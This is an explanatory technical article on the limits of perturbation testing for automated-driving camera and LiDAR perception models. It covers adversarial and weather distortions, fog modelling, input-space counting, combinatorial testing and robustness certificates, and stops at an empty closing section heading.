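# The limits of perturbation testing for camera and LiDAR perception models

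## How perception models are tested by distorting recorded inputs

An automated vehicle carries cameras and often a LiDAR, a sensor that fires laser pulses and times their echoes to measure distance. A perception model is a learned model, today nearly always a neural network, that turns the output of these sensors into a description the vehicle can act on, such as a lorry thirty metres ahead, a lane that bends left, or free space beside a parked van. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual architecture as a chain of four modules (sensing, perception, planning and control), though some "end-to-end" designs go from pixels to steering commands in a single network. An error early in the chain can affect the later modules; for example, a planner cannot brake for a pedestrian who is missing from its list of objects.

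A common way to test a camera or LiDAR perception model is to distort sensor data recorded on real roads and check whether the model's output goes wrong. The distortion may imitate fog, glare, blur or a failing sensor, or a search algorithm may look for the tiny change that most degrades the output. The method is inexpensive and repeatable, and it has exposed many errors. But every test starts from a recording, called the seed input, and all the seed inputs together are a tiny sample of what a sensor could produce (the input space). They are a small sample even of what sensors produce in use. It is therefore still uncertain how far good results on distorted recordings carry over to the road, and the answer depends largely on the details of how the tests work.

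### From sensor data to a score

A camera frame is a grid of numbers. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) presents a driving dataset from Boston and Singapore that has become a standard benchmark. Each of its six cameras records twelve frames a second at 1,600 × 900 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, usually a whole number from 0 to 255, so a frame holds 4.32 million numbers. Camera frames have since grown, and the raw frames in the KITScenes LongTail dataset, introduced in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), hold about 21 million numbers each.

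A LiDAR point cloud is a list of points with no underlying grid. Each entry gives the position (x, y, z) of one reflecting spot and the strength of its echo. The nuScenes sensor has 32 beams, spins twenty times a second and produces up to 1.4 million points per second, or 70,000 per turn. The points thin out quickly with distance, so an object can have 12,000 points at three metres but at most a hundred at 80 metres. Where no echo returns, the list has no entry, so empty air and a surface that absorbed the pulse look the same in the data.

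A detector takes either kind of input, or both, and produces a list of boxes. Each box has a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", a centre, a width, length and height, a heading angle, and a confidence between 0 and 1. To score the detector, human annotators draw the correct boxes and a program matches the detector's boxes to them. If the test set contains 100 cars and the detector, at some confidence cut-off, outputs 90 car boxes of which 81 match a real car, its precision is 90% (81 of 90) and its recall is 81% (81 of 100). A lower cut-off finds more cars but usually adds more false detections. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and its mean over all classes, mAP, is the main score on most leaderboards.

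Many benchmarks count a detection as a match only if its box overlaps the annotated box by a set fraction. The benchmark by Caesar and colleagues instead matches boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground, at thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, because a pedestrian's box is so narrow that a small position error leaves no overlap. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) notes that the same benchmark's scoring leaves out any annotated object that has no LiDAR or radar return.

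### Why the recordings fall short

A model's average score on a test set reflects only the conditions in that set, and most driving is uneventful. *ROVR-Open-Dataset* (2025) describes a dataset that deliberately keeps driving conditions at their natural frequency. About 70% of its training frames show normal highway driving, 11% show night and 4% show rain. Caesar and colleagues hand-picked their thousand scenes for interest, and 19.4% of them include rain and 11.6% take place at night, but the most common object class still outnumbers the rarest by ten thousand to one. The KITScenes team sought out accidents, road closures and bad weather, yet 88% of their scenarios take place in daylight. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a review, finds that far fewer datasets document fog, snow, glare or reflections from wet roads than document night or rain.

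Combinations of conditions are also rarer than each condition alone. If rain fills 4% of frames and night 11%, and the two are independent, about one frame in 230 shows rain at night, and fewer still also contain a cyclist. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2021) uses one of the few datasets with a real dense-fog test set. Its 786 scenes contain 1,186 cars, 490 pedestrians and only 28 cyclists, so detecting or missing one cyclist changes cyclist recall by 3.6 percentage points. Collecting more data is slow and expensive, and it depends on the weather.

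The shortage is partly due to researchers' habits. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) points to many real datasets from unusual places and weather that researchers rarely use, and reports that current models fail systematically on several of them. Still, no collection comes close to covering every combination of object, weather, light and road, so the obvious remedy is to create the missing inputs by altering plentiful ones.

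Tian, Pei and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, brought that idea to driving. They took seed images from a public self-driving competition and applied nine transformations, among them changes of brightness, blur, rotation, rain and fog. Then they compared the steering angles that three neural networks produced. Labelling every new image by hand would have defeated the purpose, so they used a rule: after the distortion, the squared gap between the network's angle and the human driver's angle for the seed image must stay below λ times the network's mean squared error on undistorted images. With λ set to 5, the rain images alone gave 4,448 violations. (They guided part of the search by neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that a test set activates.)

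### Adversarial perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is the most harmful change within a fixed budget. Write x for the input, y for the correct label, f for the model and L for the loss, a number that grows as the output departs from the label. Training pushes the loss down; the tester now pushes it up, by changing the input and leaving the model alone:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

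The norm ‖δ‖∞ measures the size of δ by the largest change to any single number in the input, so the constraint means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. The set of inputs that satisfy it is the "norm ball" around x. With this norm, the ball is a box. For two pixels, it is a square with sides of length 2ε, centred on the seed input. The ordinary Euclidean length instead gives a round ball, which permits a large change to a few pixels if the rest do not change.

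Two pixels are enough to follow the search by hand. Let pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let a linear classifier compute the score

s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.2

and report a pedestrian whenever s is positive. The seed input is x = (0.6, 0.4), and a pedestrian is in fact there. The score is 1.2 − 1.2 + 0.2 = 0.2, so the classifier is right. Under the usual logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−s)), the loss is 0.598. The gradient of that loss with respect to the two pixels is (−0.90, +1.35), which means that darkening the first pixel and brightening the second both make matters worse. Each pixel may move by the full ε whatever the other does, so only the signs of the gradient count. Take ε = 0.05. The step is δ = (−0.05, +0.05), the new input is (0.55, 0.45), and the new score is 1.10 − 1.35 + 0.2 = −0.05. The classifier no longer reports a pedestrian, and the loss has risen to 0.718.

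The classifier fails only in a small triangle in one corner of the square, about 2% of the area. Random noise of the same strength would miss this triangle roughly 49 times in 50, but a single gradient step reaches it.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced this one-step rule, δ = ε · sign(gradient), and showed why it has a larger effect on real images than on toy ones. For a linear model, the score shifts by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the average absolute weight is m and the input has n numbers, the shift is εmn, which grows with n even though the change to each pixel stays the same. In a frame of 4.32 million numbers, changing each by one grey level (ε = 1/255) produces the same shift of 0.25 as in the example if the average absolute weight is only 0.000015. In the paper's demonstration, the error rate of a linear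 classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

The single step is exact for a linear model, but a deep network is nonlinear, so the gradient at the seed input is only a local guide. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues therefore take many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and moving any pixel outside the box back to its edge. A strong search may take thousands of steps per image, according to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025). Mądry and colleagues restarted their search on small images from 100,000 random points in the box and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which they took as a sign that no other gradient-based search would do much better. They did not rule out isolated points with far higher loss.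 A search that finds no failure is therefore evidence of robustness around one seed input, but not a robustness certificate, which is a proof for the whole box.

These methods all assume that someone can edit the recorded data directly, which is rarely possible on a street. A second line of work makes the changes in the physical scene instead. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) broadly divides such methods into printed patterns that a camera picks up and objects or signals that alter a LiDAR's point cloud. The perturbation budget for a printed patch limits its area rather than how much each pixel can change. The patch also has to keep working as the vehicle approaches and the light changes.

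### Contextual perturbation

Nobody tailors fog to the weak spots of a particular network. A contextual perturbation is a fixed distortion that imitates some condition of use, applied in the same way whatever model is under test. The pattern comes from image classification. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying fifteen corruptions, each at five levels of severity, to a well-known set of photographs. They also put the difference from adversarial testing into symbols. With C a set of corruptions, each with its real-world frequency, corruption robustness is the average

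E over c in C of P(f(c(x)) = y)

while adversarial robustness is the minimum of P(f(x + δ) = y) over all small δ. One describes typical performance in bad conditions, the other performance at the worst point nearby, and a model can do well on either while failing the other.

For driving, the catalogue has grown. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, assembled 72 perturbations for the two sensors. Most of those in general use fit into five families:

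| Family | Camera | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian and impulse noise, compression artefacts | Gaussian, uniform or impulse noise on the points |
| Blur | defocus, motion and zoom blur | smearing of points through motion |
| Weather and light | fog, rain, snow, frost, sun glare | fog, rain, snow, strong sunlight |
| Geometry | elastic deformation, pixelation | shear, scaling, rotation |
| Sensor faults | a camera that drops out | fewer beams, narrower field of view, crosstalk |

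A severity level is the strength of the distortion on a fixed scale, usually of three or five steps. The scale is mostly not a physical measurement. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) increased each camera distortion in their library until they could no longer make out the scene, set the maximum just below that point, and divided the range into five equal steps. Level 5 therefore depends on human eyesight. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023), the light setting for one kind of noise adds 0.1% spurious points and the heavy setting adds 50%. Level 3 fog and level 3 motion blur have no unit in common, and a higher level does not always mean a larger error. In the 2026 study by Lambertenghi and colleagues, the steering error rose steadily with severity for 32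 of 42 camera perturbations, and stayed flat, reversed or varied irregularly for the others.

Benchmarks nevertheless combine these levels into one figure. For instance, *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) reports results over 27 LiDAR and camera corruptions, averaged across severity levels 1 to 5. Such a mean gives light snow and very heavy snow equal weight, however often each occurs. It leaves out the real-world frequencies in Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition, as does their own benchmark. The mean is therefore useful for ranking models but not for estimating how often a model will fail in service.

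Fog in a LiDAR shows what a contextual perturbation does to the data, number by number. In the simplest version, which Lambertenghi and colleagues run on their vehicle, a return from a surface at distance d survives with probability

P(d) = exp(−αd)

and a random draw decides for each point whether to keep or delete it. The coefficient α sets the severity. Hahner and colleagues pair values of α with visibility in metres, and two of their values give the following:

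| α (per metre) | Visibility | Survival at 10 m | Survival at 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | about 600 m | 95% | 78% |
| 0.06 | about 50 m | 55% | 5% |

Each metre of fog removes the same fraction of the remaining signal, about 6% in the denser fog, so the far half of the scene is lost long before the near half.

Real fog has more complicated effects. Hahner and colleagues model the laser pulse itself, which crosses the fog twice, so the echo's power falls as exp(−2αd). In the dense case, a quarter of one percent is left at 50 metres. The sensor may still register an echo that weak, but a worse problem is that droplets also reflect light. When the fog's reflection is stronger than the object's, the sensor reports a point at the wrong distance. In one of their examples, this happens with a solid object 30 metres away. These false points gather in directions where the beam meets nothing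 solid nearby, a pattern that random deletion cannot reproduce. Lambertenghi and colleagues add some artificial near-field returns to their quick version but otherwise keep it simplified, because the full physical models ran too slowly for a moving car.

### The assumption that the label survives

Both kinds of test reuse the label of the seed input, so they need no new annotation. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) explains that the annotated boxes remain correct because the objects around the car do not move when a sensor malfunctions.

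For a small enough adversarial change, the assumption that the correct label stays the same almost certainly holds. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of its range, so a change below that size cannot have turned one object into another. For larger changes, people have to judge whether the label still applies. Goodfellow and colleagues defended ε = 0.25 for handwritten digits because each pixel is essentially ink or no ink and people can still read the result easily. The same limit would be harder to defend for a grey pedestrian against a grey wall.

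Testing a model against the original annotations assumes that the distorted input still contains enough information to recover them. Heavy contextual distortion can break this assumption. If a pedestrian 50 metres away has 20 LiDAR returns in the clear recording, an average of one survives at α = 0.06, and none survives in about 36% of draws. In those draws the annotation still correctly lists the pedestrian, but no model could detect them from the point cloud. The same problem arises when fog completely hides a pedestrian in a camera image. A test that counts the miss as an error is then measuring the effect of the fog on the image rather than the model's ability to interpret it.

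Testers mostly respond by excluding distortions that hide the object or make the correct answer unclear. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity level 5 of ImageNet-C because the corruption often hides the object. In the 2025 study, Lambertenghi and colleagues excluded large rotations, reflections and shears after looking at the results, since even a person could not tell how to steer from such an image. Tian and colleagues had already faced this problem with rotated road images. The correct steering angle is unclear after a 30-degree rotation, so they counted errors as bugs only when the rotation was small. The nuScenes rule about objects without returns makes a similar exclusion in advance.

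The trimming is sensible for comparing two models but less suited to judging a vehicle, because the pedestrian in the fog is still on the road and a list of boxes can't represent the correct response, which is to slow down or hand over control. A steering rule like DeepTest's similarly doesn't check speed. In heavy rain, the right steering angle may well be unchanged while the right speed is lower.

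### Which conditions count, and where the test runs

Whether a test should include dense fog depends on the system's operational design domain (ODD), the stated set of conditions (roads, weather, light, traffic) in which it is designed to work. Tang and colleagues describe the ODD as a restriction that designers impose from the start; on the industry's scale of automation, a level 4 system drives itself only inside its ODD, and only a level 5 system has no such limit. An ODD can also serve as a test plan. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) combines four types of route with six kinds of weather and light, then adds one well-lit case, for a total of 25 scenarios to record. A shuttle that may not operate when visibility is below 100 metres does not need to detect cyclists when visibility is 50 metres, but an onboard system must detect that fog has reduced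 visibility below the limit.

The remaining distinction is what happens to the model's output. A model-level test only evaluates it. In 2026, Lambertenghi and colleagues recorded 128 seconds of driving (3,840 images and 640 point clouds), applied each perturbation at every severity level, and compared the model's outputs with its own outputs on the undistorted recording. This method is fast and exactly repeatable, but if the detector missed a parked car in clear conditions, missing it again in fog does not count as an error.

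In a closed-loop test, the model's outputs steer a vehicle, in a simulator or on a road, and so change its next inputs. At 20 km/h, the speed of the on-road trials in the same study, a heading error of one degree moves the car about ten centimetres sideways in a second. The next frames show the road from this new position, which may be closer to a row of parked cars than any position in the training data. The model may correct its error there, or its next error may add to the first. Replaying a recording cannot show which would happen, because each frame comes from the original driver's path, regardless of the model's outputs.

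## How much of the input space tests around known inputs can reach

A tester can work out by simple counting how much of the input space is reachable from a set of seed inputs. The answer depends on whether the tester counts pixel arrays, scenes or combinations of distortions.

### Counting pixel arrays

The end-to-end driving model that Lambertenghi and colleagues tested on the road receives colour frames of 800 × 503 pixels. A frame therefore holds 1,207,200 numbers with 256 possible levels each, and the number of possible frames is

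256^1,207,200 ≈ 10^2,907,000

or a one followed by 2.9 million zeros. Suppose a tester lets every number in a recorded frame move by up to 8 levels in either direction, a common budget in research on small images. Each number can then take at most 17 values (fewer near black or white), so this norm ball holds at most 17^1,207,200, or about 10^1,485,000, frames. That is far too many to run, yet as a share of the input space it is at most

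(17/256)^1,207,200 ≈ 10^−1,421,829

A billion recorded frames, each with its own ball, cover a billion times as much of the input space as one frame does, but that is still only about 10^−1,421,820 of it.

Even with larger balls or smaller images, each ball covers a tiny share of the input space. Changes of up to 64 levels either way would ruin most photographs, yet a ball that size would still cover only about 10^−359,000 of the space. The driving model crops its frames to 800 × 264 pixels, which brings the share for the 8-level ball to about 10^−746,000. LiDAR data has the same problem. A sensor that records 70,000 distances per turn, each to the nearest centimetre over 200 metres, has about 10^301,000 possible outputs.

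### Counting realistic scenes

Almost all possible pixel arrays are coloured noise that no camera on a road will ever produce, so a tester can ignore them. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) describes natural images as a thin curved surface inside the space of all pixel arrays. A norm ball around one image contains a small patch of that surface, with slight changes of hue and brightness, and a lot of noise on either side. The same scene from another angle lies outside the ball, further along the surface, and images with snow or lens flare lie further still.

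The surface seems to have far fewer dimensions than the pixel count suggests. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated the number of dimensions from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. Doubling the search radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours on a line, quadruples it on a sheet, and multiplies it by 2^d in d dimensions, so d can be estimated from how fast the number grows. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 numbers per image, the estimate was between 26 and 43, depending on how many neighbours they used. As a check, they generated dog pictures with a network that had ten free inputs, and the estimate settled near ten. They did not measure a driving dataset, but their estimate for MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, was similar (22 to 37).

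The input space should be counted in scenes rather than pixels. Describing a scene with 20 factors, such as the height of the sun, the density of the rain, the curve of the road and the distance to the nearest vehicle, gives 10^20 combinations if each factor has ten levels. A million cars each recording 30 frames a second for an hour a day would need about 2.5 million years to cover them all, even if no two frames showed the same combination. Many scenes also need more than 20 factors. Each additional vehicle needs two for its position and one each for heading, type and colour, so four vehicles take up all 20, leaving none for the weather.

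The covering number of a set is the smallest number of balls of radius r that together contain it. For a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, box-shaped balls give a covering number of (1/(2r))^d whenever 1/(2r) is a whole number. Ten levels per factor correspond to r = 0.05. With 20 factors, halving the radius multiplies the count by 2^20, or about a million. With the dimensions that Pope and colleagues estimated for ImageNet, ten levels would give between 10^26 and 10^43 cells.

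This count is also a worst case. Many cells are empty, since deep snow and a temperature of 35 °C do not occur together, and others are so rare that they hardly affect overall risk. Neural networks also learn from far less data than a full covering would require. Pope and colleagues note that the theoretical number of samples grows exponentially with intrinsic dimension, while real networks often learn from a few hundred or a few thousand images per class. A tester can also estimate the average failure rate without testing every cell, provided the samples are drawn at random from real use. Distorted copies of old recordings do not meet this condition. The covering count applies to the stronger claim that no cell contains a failure.

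Even one test in every cell would support that claim only if the model behaved smoothly between the tested points. The usual measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast a function f can change:

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖

If a model's score is m above the threshold at a tested point, it cannot fall below the threshold within a distance of m/L. For the two-pixel pedestrian classifier, with s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.2, L is 2 + 3 = 5 when distance is the larger of the two pixel changes. The score at the seed was 0.2, so the classifier still detects the pedestrian if each pixel changes by less than 0.2/5 = 0.04. The attack in the earlier example succeeded by changing both pixels by 0.05.

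Applying the same reasoning to a cell in scene space requires a limit, L, on how fast the detector's score changes as the sun sinks or a cyclist turns. Adversarial perturbations are direct evidence that the score can change very fast in at least some directions, and a tester who has run one image per cell has not measured L.

### Counting combinations of distortions

Testers can count distortions instead of describing scenes. The camera catalogue that Lambertenghi and colleagues used has 41 types of distortion at five severity levels, which makes 205 single-distortion tests for each seed input. But on a real road, fog, dusk and a dirty lens can easily occur together. The table shows how long it would take to test combinations on the study's 3,840 recorded frames, using hardware that can distort and process a thousand images a second.

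| Distortions at once | Tests per seed | Images to process | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 205 | 787,200 | 13 minutes |
| Two | 20,500 | 79 million | 22 hours |
| Three | 1,332,500 | 5.1 billion | 59 days |
| Any number from 0 to 41 | about 8 × 10^31 | about 3 × 10^35 | about 10^25 years |

The last row is 6^41 because each type may be absent or present at one of five levels. This count ignores the order of the distortions, although blurring a foggy picture gives a different result from adding fog to a blurred one. For a detector that also uses LiDAR, each camera combination can be paired with 4^31, or about 5 × 10^18, combinations of the 31 point-cloud distortions, which have three levels each.

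Most of these combinations are worthless as tests. The catalogue includes zigzag overlays and false colours, and it lists brighter and darker as separate types, so some combinations apply both. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) note in *TESTNAV* that many combinations degrade the input beyond anything realistic, so they search for those that harm the model most while changing the input least. But restricting the tests to the twelve camera distortions for weather and light still leaves 6^12, or about 2.2 billion, combinations per seed.

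### Testing every pair or triple

Engineers had this problem long before neural networks, and their standard answer is combinatorial testing. In t-way testing, the test set doesn't have to include every full combination, but for any t factors it has to include every combination of their levels. A small case shows the saving. Three kinds of weather, three kinds of light and three kinds of road make 27 combinations. The nine tests below contain every pair:

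| | Day | Dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | motorway | city | rural |
| Rain | city | rural | motorway |
| Fog | rural | motorway | city |

Each road type appears once in every row and once in every column, so it is paired with every kind of weather and every kind of light.

The saving from t-way coverage grows with the number of conditions. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) proves that the number of data points needed rises exponentially with the number of conditions for full coverage, but only polynomially for t-way coverage with a fixed t. In the paper's example, 20 conditions with three values each have 3^20 = 3,486,784,401 full combinations but only 1,710 pairs of values. (There are 30,780 triples; the paper prints 10,260, apparently because it multiplies by 9 instead of 27.) Each test contains 190 pairs.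 A randomly chosen test covers on average a ninth of the pairs not yet covered, so some set of 64 tests covers all 1,710.

Cheng and colleagues also let experts require more data for important conditions and rule out impossible combinations. *ComOpT* (2021) applies the same scheme to whole driving scenarios and picks each new one to add as many untested combinations as possible. Both methods call for new scenes, usually from a simulator, so they can test inputs farther from the recordings than distortions of a seed can reach. However, they cover only the listed conditions, so a test set can score 100% without including a load fallen from a lorry if nobody put that on the list.

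T-way testing assumes that most failures need only a few factors to coincide. The tests in the small table cover every pair of fog, night and motorway, but none combines all three. The assumption is plausible for ordinary software, where one or two variables are often enough to trigger a fault, but a neural network adds up many weak influences. For example, a detector with a cut-off of 0.50 might give a cyclist a confidence of 0.80 and lose 0.08 with each of four mild distortions. Any three distortions leave the confidence at 0.56, so the detector passes every test that combines up to three. All four together lower it to 0.48, and the detector no longer reports the cyclist.

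Testing one picture per cell also assumes that the picture represents the whole cell. One picture of rain at night in a city, for example, stands in for all such pictures. The objection about smoothness applies here too, and these cells are much larger. A tester could put many pictures in each cell and estimate a failure rate, but the number needed is a question of statistics rather than coverage.

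### Predicting the combinations nobody ran

In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) use tests that combine few distortions to predict the results of tests that combine more. The user of their tool, TestifAI, chooses some distortions and severity levels. With three distortions at six levels each, including "absent", there are 216 combinations: one with no distortion, 15 with one, 75 with two and 125 with all three. TestifAI runs the 91 with at most two distortions on a set of labelled inputs and records how often the model is right.

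If distortions acted independently, a model's accuracy on a combination of them could be found by multiplying its accuracies on each one. A model that is right on 90% of blurred images, 80% of enlarged ones and 70% of low-contrast ones would be right on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% of images with all three. Since distortions often interact, the tool instead trains a random forest (a vote among 100 decision trees) on the results with up to two distortions and uses it to predict the results for the remaining 125 combinations. It also saves time within each test by processing images in batches of 100 and stopping once the running results level off.

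Arif and colleagues checked the predictions against exhaustive runs on five tasks, including traffic signs and a YOLOv11 object detector on 1,000 urban driving images. More than 90% of the predictions were within 0.1 of the true accuracy. In the hardest region, where all three distortions were at level 3 or above, the largest error in the average was 0.109. Prediction alone reduced the number of model runs by 58%, and adding early stopping increased the reduction to as much as 83%.

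This is decent evidence that simpler tests can predict average accuracy under several distortions, at least for the three or four distortions Arif and colleagues tried. It does not settle the problem of the cyclist, because an average over a thousand images can be correct to within a few points while the model fails on a handful of images in a way that no pair of distortions would have revealed. They acknowledge that their tool may be wrong when an effect appears only with three or more distortions together, and suggest running a modest number of three-way tests where a user suspects such an effect. They also found that automatic scores of image quality do not reliably separate usable from hopeless inputs, because one of two images with the same score could be recognisable and the other not. All 216 combinations apply to the same seed images, so even accurate predictions cover only degraded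 versions of those scenes.

### What a robustness certificate proves

There are always untested inputs between the points a tester tries. A robustness certificate covers those around one seed input with a proof. Huang's *Testing Deep Neural Networks* defines the "maximum safe radius" as the distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example. A successful attack sets an upper limit on that radius, and a certificate sets a lower limit. For the two-pixel classifier, both limits are 0.04, the distance at which the score is exactly zero.

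A deep network takes more work, since the verifier has to bound the output over a whole box of inputs without trying them one by one. A hidden layer of two ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, is enough to show how:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.9)

s = h₁ − h₂ + 0.06

The seed is again (0.6, 0.4), where the score is 0.16, and each pixel may again move by 0.05. Over that box, h₁ lies between 0.10 and 0.30, and h₂ between 0 and 0.20. Combining the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂ gives a lower bound of 0.10 − 0.20 + 0.06 = −0.04, so the proof fails. But no input in the box has such a low score, because h₁ reaches its minimum only at x₁ = 0.55 and h₂ its maximum only at x₁ = 0.65. The verifier can cut the box in half at x₁ = 0.60 and repeat the calculation. The lower bound is now 0.01 in both halves, which proves that the classifier reports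 the pedestrian for every input in the box.

Modern verifiers start with tighter bounds than these, but they still rely on splitting, and the number of pieces can grow very rapidly. Huang puts the number of on-off patterns of a network's units at more than 2^10,000.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) shows recent progress on a benchmark of six networks trained specifically to be easy to certify. The benchmark uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that the classification stays the same throughout the ball. With a budget of 2 levels out of 255, the best network classified 83.5% of the undistorted images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0%. With a budget of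 8 levels, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%, so the network trained for the larger ball misclassified more than two in five undistorted images. Across all six networks, 5% of the proofs were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

Driving models are much bigger than that. The competition includes an object detector, but it takes 52 × 52 pixel images, which contain about 1/150 as many numbers as an 800 × 503 frame, and its designers replaced the main part of the original network with a much smaller one. The property to prove is also fairly weak. The detector must still place at least one box on the same object with enough confidence, but it could do so while also reporting an obstacle that isn't there.

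Randomised smoothing scales better because it treats the network as a black box. It adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes a majority vote. Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, give the standard result. If the winning class takes at least a share p of the votes under Gaussian noise of strength σ, the vote cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

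r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, r is 1.16 on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the 1,207,200 numbers of the driving frame, that allows each to change by about a quarter of one grey level. The guarantee applies to the vote rather than to the original model, and it has a small chance of being wrong, because p comes from a finite sample of noisy copies.

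Niazi and colleagues object that these balls consist largely of changes that never happen in reality. They instead find the 500 images in a dataset most similar to the input and shape the noise along the directions in which those images differ. At σ = 0.5, on a sample of 100 portraits in which the model had to detect a smile, ordinary smoothing certified 45% and the new method 92%. These figures are not quite comparable, because the same σ gives different amounts of noise in the two methods. The certified region also has no width outside the chosen directions, of which there are at most 500, and its shape depends on having similar images available.

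### Certificates for haze and camera movement

A proof can also follow a contextual perturbation instead of filling a ball. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, write haze as a mixture of the image and a fixed haze colour C:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

The image is clear at ε = 0 and shows only the haze colour at ε = 1. A test at ε = 0.4 checks one image and could miss a failure at ε = 0.3. The verifier instead treats ε as an unknown between 0 and some limit p, and proves that no value in that range changes the classification.

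Paterson and colleagues did this for two small networks that read speed-limit signs, using 30 images of 32 × 32 pixels. In every case, the haze level at which the proof first failed matched the level they had found with ordinary tests, so the tests had missed no failures at lower haze levels. The norm-ball radius was a poor guide to haze tolerance. For one sign, both networks had the same radius of 0.002, about half a grey level, but one tolerated haze up to 0.451 and the other only up to 0.225. For another sign, the network with the smaller radius withstood more haze. These are selected examples from a small experiment, but they show that a certificate for one kind of change cannot replace a certificate for another, even on the same image.

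The haze certificate also covers much less than what people normally mean by haze. As ε rises, the image moves along a straight line from the seed to a blank picture, and the proof covers part of that line. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, which this formula doesn't capture. In tests of larger networks, one class of speed sign seemed almost immune to haze because the networks assigned blank images to that class, so its signs were still classified "correctly" after they had vanished.

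Durand and colleagues extended such proofs to camera movement. When a camera turns or shifts, the image of a flat object such as a road sign changes by a known formula, so the verifier can bound the value of every pixel over a range of angles or positions. For a classifier that decides whether a runway is visible, they certified 16% of test images against shifts of 10 centimetres and 1% against rotations of one degree. On a benchmark of German traffic signs, they certified none for rotations of up to 5 degrees or shifts of up to a metre. In that benchmark, 178 proof attempts ran out of time, so it is unknown whether a failure exists in those cases. Another benchmark in the 2026 competition, for indoor scenes, uses movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

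### Scenes with no seed nearby

All these certificates have the same logical form. *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks* (Downing and Bultan, 2025) states it for classification: the network gives every input x′ within a distance r of the seed x the same class as x. The paper extends this to many seeds by requiring it for each one, so the claim covers the union of the balls of radius r around the seeds. The network's output for an input outside every ball, right or wrong, does not affect whether the claim is true.

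Most real inputs lie outside the balls around known inputs. Suppose a white lane marking has a pixel level of 220 and the road beside it has a level of 60. If the camera turns just enough to shift the image sideways by one pixel, pixels along the marking's edge change by 160 levels, which is 20 times the 8-level budget. At 20 km/h and 30 frames a second, the car moves about 18 centimetres between frames, so the ball around one frame usually does not contain the next. The real inputs it does contain mostly show the same view with a little sensor noise or a slight change in brightness.

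If no seed resembles a picture of an overturned lorry across the lane, the nearest recording may show an empty road and differ from that picture by tens or hundreds of levels in thousands of pixels. A certificate for the empty road would need a far larger radius to include the lorry, and it would then prove that the detector reports an empty road when a lorry is on it. The ball of inputs within the radius has to be small enough that the correct answer is the same throughout. If a pedestrian's coat is only 16 levels darker than the wall behind, balls with a radius of 8 levels around the pictures with and without the pedestrian already touch. Downing and Bultan treat the overlap between balls with different labels as uncertain and don't count errors there.

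An unfamiliar layout raises the same difficulty even if every object in it is familiar. A certificate for an image of a cyclist beside a van and another for an image of a cyclist in front of a bus can't be combined to cover a cyclist between a van and a bus, because each certificate holds only for a region around one complete image.

Proofs can work without seeds when the input is small. The 2026 competition includes controllers whose inputs are two to six numbers describing the state of a system, and the task is to prove a safety property over the entire bounded range of states. Designers can write down which states are unsafe, but nobody has a formula for "all images that contain a pedestrian". As Downing and Bultan observe, anyone who knew the correct boundaries between classes could use them as the classifier instead of training a network. Proofs about images rely on the seed's label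 in place of a formula, so they have to stay close to the seed.

One partial way around this is to generate the images with a second network. In a benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, an image generator takes an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway, plus two numbers for variation in the surroundings, and passes the image to the network that steers. A verifier can then check ranges of those four numbers without starting from a recorded frame. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it doesn't cover a fire engine parked across the taxiway unless the generator can produce one.

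## Whether coverage scores show that testing is adequate

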